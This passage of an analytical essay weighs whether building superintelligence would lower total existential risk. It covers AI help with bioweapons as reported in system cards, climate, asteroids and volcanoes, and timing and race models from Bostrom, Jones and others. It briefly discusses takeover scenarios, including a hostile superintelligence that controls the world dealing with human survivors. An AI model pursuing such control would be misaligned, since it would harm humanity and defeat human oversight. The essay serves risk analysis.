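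The models' mistakes seem to have limited their usefulness. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell during the trial. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes and could coach a beginner much more closely, so the trial is weak evidence of what it could do. But Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

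AI companies publish their own assessments of newer models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as a precaution as if it had crossed the lower threshold, but judged that it had not crossed the higher one. The model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make errors that only an expert would catch.

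The margin may be narrowing. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its verdict on the higher threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon. It rated the resulting catastrophic risk as low, but higher than for any of its previous models. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 somewhat less capable in this respect than Mythos 5.

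OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. OpenAI treats the model as able to give beginners meaningful help with known threats, but not as able to help experts create highly dangerous new ones. Astra passed three of the four tests for the lower level and none of the four for the higher. OpenAI suspects that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for beginners, and written tests measure this skill poorly. In the wet-lab trial, models that did well on such tests gave beginners little clear advantage.

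These companies are judging their own products and have a commercial interest in a favourable result. For the lower threshold, though, both have assumed the worse result without waiting for proof.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Much of what AI contributes to biology could help attackers as well as defenders. In an exercise that Anthropic describes, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but independent graders could not reliably tell their teams' plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. These results are encouraging for defence, although nobody tested the plans. A model that can stand in for a missing specialist could also do so for an attacker.

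Suppose that AI multiplies the yearly number of dangerous releases by k, either because attackers succeed more often or because more people try. Defence then breaks even if it cuts the share of releases that become catastrophes by more than

1 − 1/k

That share has to fall by 29% if k is 1.4 and by 90% if k is 10. The trial's estimate of 1.4 is for laboratory tasks with 2025 models, so it can't be used as the value of k for a superintelligence, but the formula shows how quickly the demands on defence would grow as k rises.

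A superintelligence could give both attackers and defenders the knowledge they lack, and the outcome would then depend on their other constraints. Attackers would still need materials and equipment, so screening orders for synthetic DNA could become more important as AI improves. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. Defenders have to protect billions of people, but they have far more money and can work openly. They can also use good respirators, which protect against even airborne pathogens that nobody has designed yet.

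Attackers can also adapt sooner than hospitals, but AI companies can give defenders a lead by restricting who may use their models for advanced biology. Anthropic does this, with exceptions for vetted researchers. That lead could end if another developer released a similar model without restrictions. In June, Anthropic also thought that a sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing it. Attackers therefore seem likely to benefit first. Defenders could benefit more in the long run, but only if governments build up detection and physical protection before they need them.

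Even a successful attack would probably not cause extinction, since a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. In 2025, the research organisation RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through pathogens, nuclear war or malicious geoengineering. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found that AI is currently unlikely to do so on its own, but could cause great devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and decision-making power. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war concern him more than AI doom.

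Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could take its time dealing with survivors. This is a good objection to relying on the number of survivors as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence. It applies much less to a human attacker, who would have one pathogen and no control over what the survivors did next.

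### Climate change

The main obstacles to stopping climate change are deploying clean technology and getting countries to agree. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, but fossil fuels supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, new power lines need permits, and countries that sell oil are reluctant to stop.

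Cheaper technology can make environmental agreements easier to reach. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because manufacturers expected to have substitutes. A superintelligence might help in the same way with cement or aviation fuel by finding a clean version that costs less than the polluting one. Companies would have a reason to switch even if no treaty required it.

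Removing carbon dioxide from the air is harder because it usually produces nothing people want to buy. At $500 a tonne, removing ten billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of current emissions, would cost $5 trillion, or more than 4% of world output. If a superintelligence cut the price to $50, the bill would fall to $500 billion, but each government would still prefer the others to pay it.

Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space, might be cheap enough for one country to do alone, and countries could disagree violently about how much cooling they wanted. If a war or a change of government stopped it suddenly, the warming it had been masking would return within years. A superintelligence could predict the regional effects better, but it could not give every country its preferred climate. The same knowledge could also help someone change the climate maliciously,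 as in RAND's scenario.

AI uses a growing amount of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 by 2030, or just under 3%. These figures include data centres that do other work, though AI is the main reason for the growth. The agency estimates that data centres' electricity use emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 0.5% of energy emissions. It also estimates that wide use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories more efficiently, could cut energy emissions by about 5% in 2035. The savings could therefore be much larger than data centres' emissions, but they depend on people adopting the applications, while the data centres use electricity either way. A superintelligence might need far more computing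 power than these projections assume.

Climate change could cause immense harm without threatening human survival. Bostrom's scenario for extinction from climate change is a runaway greenhouse effect like the one that may have happened on Venus. He hoped that people would have the technology to stop it before it became dangerous. Most climate scientists consider this scenario very unlikely. A superintelligence that solved climate change would therefore do a great deal of good but might reduce the risk of extinction only slightly.

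### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Natural hazards are a small part of existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now. But humans have already survived for a long time, which limits how common such events can be. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is r, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of the species, is

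(1 − r)^200,000

That chance would be less than one in a million if r were 1 in 14,000, and about 10% if r were 1 in 87,000. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded from this in 2019 that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century. The longer history of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate ten times lower.

One objection is that only surviving species can study their own past, so they will always find an unbroken record of survival, however lucky they were. Bostrom raised this problem in 2002. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the resulting bias is probably small. Astronomers can also avoid this bias when estimating asteroid risk by counting asteroids directly.

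Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of those that come near the Earth and knew that none was on course to hit it within a century. Only the undiscovered 5% still posed a risk, so the chance for the next hundred years fell to about 1 in 120,000. For larger asteroids, which are more likely to cause extinction, Ord puts the chance below 1 in 150 million. Astronomers achieved this reduction with telescopes and cataloguing, without any help from a superintelligence.

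Deflection also looks feasible. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. A superintelligence could find the remaining objects sooner and design better ways to move them. However, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Dangerous asteroids are so rare that misuse of the system might be the greater risk.

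Supervolcanoes erupt more often. A 2018 study led by Jonathan Rougier estimated that the largest eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, or a 0.6% chance each century. Humans survived one at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and another in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago, so extinction is much less likely than an eruption. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his main list because he thought they were too unlikely to end humanity.

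The main obstacle here is that nobody knows how to prevent such an eruption. Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA, suggested cooling the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through the surrounding rock. That would take thousands of years, and careless drilling might trigger an eruption. A superintelligence could probably do more by finding ways to grow food through several years of dim sunlight, which would also help after a nuclear war.

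RAND (2024) assessed volcanoes and asteroids for the US Department of Homeland Security, along with AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It expects overall global catastrophic risk to rise over the next decade, but not because of those first two hazards. Ord puts all natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. If he is right, a superintelligence that eliminated every natural hazard would remove less than 0.1% of total existential risk.

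### Threats not yet known

Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "something unforeseen", because he thought it would be foolish to assume that people had already imagined every serious danger. In a milder case, manufacturers began selling CFCs around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists did not publish a warning that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk from natural threats is low, including unknown ones, so the unforeseen dangers most worth worrying about will probably come from new technology.

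The argument for general intelligence is strongest here, because a superintelligence could study whatever threat appeared and invent a response, whereas a vaccine factory is little use against anything but disease. But a superintelligence would also speed up the invention of new technologies, some of which might be the dangerous kind described in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If it made discoveries ten times faster, each would have to be less than a tenth as dangerous for the yearly risk to fall. If the number of dangerous discoveries were limited, the total risk could fall with a smaller reduction in the danger of each, since humanity would eventually face them all anyway.

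Nobody can measure how well a system would handle threats that nobody can describe. A partial test would be to train an AI only on records from before 1974 and see whether it could identify the danger from CFCs. Success would show only that the system could find one hidden danger when the clues were already in the scientific literature, not that it could find a danger without such clues or stop one in time.

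| Threat | Main bottleneck | Plausible help | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Production and deployment | Earlier detection, broad vaccines, cheaper respirators | Help for attackers |
| Climate change | Deployment and agreement | Clean technology that costs less than fossil fuels | Conflict over geoengineering; AI's electricity use |
| Asteroids | Production of telescopes and deflection systems | Faster searches, better deflection | Deliberate redirection towards the Earth |
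| Supervolcanoes | Knowledge | Food production without much sunlight | Drilling that sets off an eruption |
| Unknown threats | Knowledge | Rapid analysis and invention | Faster discovery of dangerous technologies |

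## Whether building superintelligence lowers total existential risk

Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known opponents of superintelligence, propose a treaty with no end date but still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to build it, and simple arithmetic shows what each side would have to know to be right.

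### When waiting pays

Let r be the yearly existential risk from everything except superintelligence, p the chance that building it now ends in catastrophe, and q that chance if people wait T years. Suppose for the moment that a successful system would remove all the other risks at once. Building now gives humanity a 1 − p chance of survival. If people wait, humanity has to survive T years of other dangers and then the launch, so waiting is better when

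(1 − r)^T × (1 − q) > 1 − p

If r is 0.1%, T is 20 and p is 10%, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving the wait, and waiting lowers total existential risk if it brings q below about 8.2%. Twenty years of research would therefore have to remove a little under a fifth of the danger. The table keeps p at 10% and shows how low q has to be in other cases.

| Yearly risk from other causes | Wait of 10 years | Wait of 20 years | Wait of 50 years |
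|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% | Waiting can't pay |
| 1% | 0.5% | Waiting can't pay | Waiting can't pay |

In the last three cases, humanity would be more likely to die out during the wait than in a launch today, so waiting would raise total risk even if the later launch were perfectly safe. The same is true at r = 0.1% if p is only 1%, because a 20-year wait carries a risk of about 2%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks. It also warns that q may not fall. A war could make the eventual launch more dangerous, and so could a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI advance suddenly when work resumed.

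### Where the numbers come from

More than half of Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk over the next hundred years comes from AI, which he put at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers 1 in 30 each, and a group of other man-made dangers 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage about 1 in 1,000 each. The risks other than AI add up to nearly 9% over the century, or about 0.09% a year, so the worked example above is close to Ord's view. If he is right, preventing nuclear war could save billions of lives but would do little to change humanity's chance of long-term survival.

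The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower estimates than Ord's. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Ord's total is about 16 times the superforecasters' figure and 2.5 times the experts'. The comparison is a little unfair because Ord also counted catastrophes that leave survivors, and his estimate runs to 2120.

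The next table shows the inequality with all three sets of figures. The yearly risks for the tournament are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another.

| | AI risk (p) | Other risks per year (r) | Waiting 20 years pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.09% | 8.3% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.04% | 2.2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.008% | 0.22% |

Ord's estimate of AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', but their figures differ much less on how much a delay would have to reduce that risk. The required cut is about a sixth on Ord's figures, a quarter on the experts' and two-fifths on the superforecasters'. People who worry less about AI also tend to worry less about other existential threats, so they have less reason to hurry than one might expect.

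There is little evidence about whether to believe superforecasters or experts on existential risk. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checks both groups' forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds that they did about equally well and that both underestimated AI progress.

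More discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much either. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to work out why they disagreed. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 0.1%, and the other group's was 20%. However, both groups gave at least a 30% chance to very bad consequences from AI within a thousand years, so they disagreed partly about how soon these might happen.

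AI researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome happening because people can't control AI, gave a median of 10%, although this is only one of the ways it could happen. The survey predates all the models in Payne's tournament.

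*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gets a very low figure for p by a different method. It counts a superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation, alongside 3,000 molecular biologists. If all of them are equally likely to do it, the extra one shortens civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days. This example implies that the biologists pose a yearly risk of about 0.3%, three times the figure in the worked example, so it makes waiting look dangerous and building look almost harmless. But it assumes that a superintelligence is no more likely than a biologist to end civilisation, which is the point in dispute.

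None of the surveys measures p. A forecast that AI will cause extinction by 2100 combines the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence with the danger of doing so, and it usually allows for some safety work in the meantime. The evidence for q is weaker still, because q depends on how fast alignment research reduces the danger, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The inequality helps show which beliefs support which conclusion, but its result is no more reliable than these guesses at p and q.

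### If success leaves some danger

A successful superintelligence might leave some of the other risks in place. Let z be the yearly risk that remains after a successful launch. From the later launch date onwards, humanity faces the same yearly risk whether it built early or late, so those years cancel out and waiting pays when

[(1 − r)/(1 − z)]^T × (1 − q) > 1 − p

In the worked example, if success removes only half of the other risks, q has to fall below 9.1%, instead of 8.2%, for waiting to lower total risk. If success removes none of them, any reduction in q is enough. If success doubled them, for example by speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, waiting would lower total risk even if q rose to 11.7%.

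Comparing building now with never building gives a different result. With r at 0.1% and p at 10%, risk from other causes would take about 105 years to add up to the risk humanity would accept in a single day by launching. Over any shorter period, building raises total existential risk even if success removes every other danger. If success removes half of the other risk, the break-even point is about 210 years away. Over a long enough period, any permanent reduction in yearly risk makes up for the risk of launching, so the comparison depends heavily on whether the reduction would last.

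*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents the most hopeful view as an objection to its own argument. This view holds that people need to prepare only for alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems. It in effect assumes that z is close to zero.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) questions the wider belief that humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Without such a fall, high risk makes the future less valuable to save. Humanity can expect only about four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century, because the later risks remain.

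A time of perils changes this result, but only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead of two, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

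Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments justify such a sharp fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained in much detail how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to underfund global public goods such as safety. He adds that people who think risk is high today attribute it to new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful.

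He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, so he doesn't try to refute the answer that a superintelligence would protect humanity. But to bring the risk down to 0.1% a century, or about 0.001% a year, with r at 0.1%, the system would have to remove 99% of the present danger from other causes. It would also have to keep doing this for many centuries, against technologies not yet invented, without becoming a danger itself.

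### Counting the deaths of people now alive

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what timing of superintelligence would be best for people alive today, a perspective philosophers call person-affecting. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

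In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying would be so low that life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

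The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. For the choice of when to launch, Bostrom lets p fall steadily as safety research progresses. Let m be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1 in 40), n the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400), and k the rate at which research reduces p. The best waiting time is

(1/k) × ln[p(m + k)/(m − n)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting is expensive because 2.5% of people die each year, 25 times the existential risk in the worked example. With p at 10%, a delay of more than about four years would cost the average person more expected life than the launch itself, even if it made the launch completely safe.

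The same calculation works for the survival of humanity if r replaces m and zero replaces n. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this approach. The table shows both answers for a launch risk that starts at 50%, with r at 0.1%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait for the lifespans of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
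| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 20 months | 3 years |

If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best for people now alive, but waiting 22 years gives humanity its highest chance of survival. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore recommend launch dates 22 years apart if one counts individual deaths and the other counts only human extinction.

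Bostrom finds that the best launch date usually moves later if people care less about years in the distant future, or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. It moves earlier if life after the launch would be much better, or if society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose from the risk. He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers can study the finished system, so he recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before using it widely.

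Effective treatments for ageing would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom says that if people became confident that such treatments would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. That seems a serious gap, since weaker AI might produce the treatments and most of the benefit in his model comes from longer lives.

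In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence may kill him before he is 65. Others objected that the paper leaves out future generations and people's wish for the world to go on after them. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but set that aside and may never do it. He also appears to have written, in a reply to readers of the paper, that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

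The paper is fairly clear about this limit and says that its models don't support any particular policy on their own. But readers may take the 97% as the existential risk that humanity should accept. The model can't show that, because it gives no value to the people who would never be born.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

The economist Charles Jones also weighs the benefits of AI against the danger, but starts from economic growth. In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a person's yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk if

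growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

With these numbers, 10% is more than 1% × 6, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, 10% is less than 2% × 6, so they should stop at once. Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking extinction to get richer still. The stopping point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), people should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, as another assumption has it, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

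Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch. If the value of extra consumption declines at the faster rate, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption has a limit. If AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life doesn't lose its value as extra consumption does, and Jones says it is in the same units as the risk of extinction.

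Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to about 3%, since more is at stake. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones also considers a simplified world with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population. Someone who wants to maximise total human welfare would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that. This result may be as much a reason to doubt that ethical assumption as to take the risk.

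Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The model also leaves out safety research. Houlden's (2024) post of the same title, *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that a pause is worthwhile in some cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) draws on a later paper of his about safety spending, which finds that in most of the cases it considers, people should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger, even if they give no weight to future generations.

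Neither of Jones's models includes the other existential risks that a superintelligence might remove. The models estimate how much danger the benefits could justify, so a launch could be justified under them and still make humanity less likely to survive.

### How rivalry raises the risk

So far, p has been a fixed property of the technology, but it also depends on how much the builders hurry. Suppose two states can each work carefully, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or hurry, with a 20% chance. If they work at the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first, and if only one hurries, it finishes first. Each state counts its own success as 1, its rival's as 0.5 and a catastrophe as 0. The table shows the average value a state can expect.

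| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0.675 | 0.4 |
| State hurries | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each state does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each then gets a payoff of 0.6 instead of the 0.675 it would get if both were careful, and everyone else faces twice the danger. If each state valued its rival's success at more than about 0.78, neither would have a reason to hurry against a careful rival. Agreements to share the benefits or control of a superintelligence could therefore lower p without any progress in alignment, if both states believed them.

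Competition also makes it harder to pause at the moment when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most. He would prefer the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is only months long. Fear of losing could also provoke a preventive attack, which would add to the dangers of waiting.

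A pause that covers only the careful states could raise the overall risk. Suppose a reckless state has a 20% chance of finishing first, and a careful state finishes first otherwise. The chance of catastrophe is 25% if the reckless state finishes first and 10% if a careful one does, so the overall risk is 13%. If the careful states pause and halve their own risk to 5%, but the reckless state's chance of finishing first rises to 50%, the overall risk rises to 15%. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects, and a strict worldwide ban could need an enforcement system that becomes oppressive.

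These reasons support designing a pause carefully more than they support racing. Bostrom himself suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. In the example above, a pause that also bound the reckless state would lower the risk.

Better safety techniques may not be enough if the people deciding whether to build superintelligence are selfish. In Binder's model, a few per cent of risk could be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Sharing safety techniques might therefore increase the danger in some cases. A ruler who would hold back at a 30% risk of catastrophe might go ahead at 10%, long before further research had reduced the risk as far as it could.
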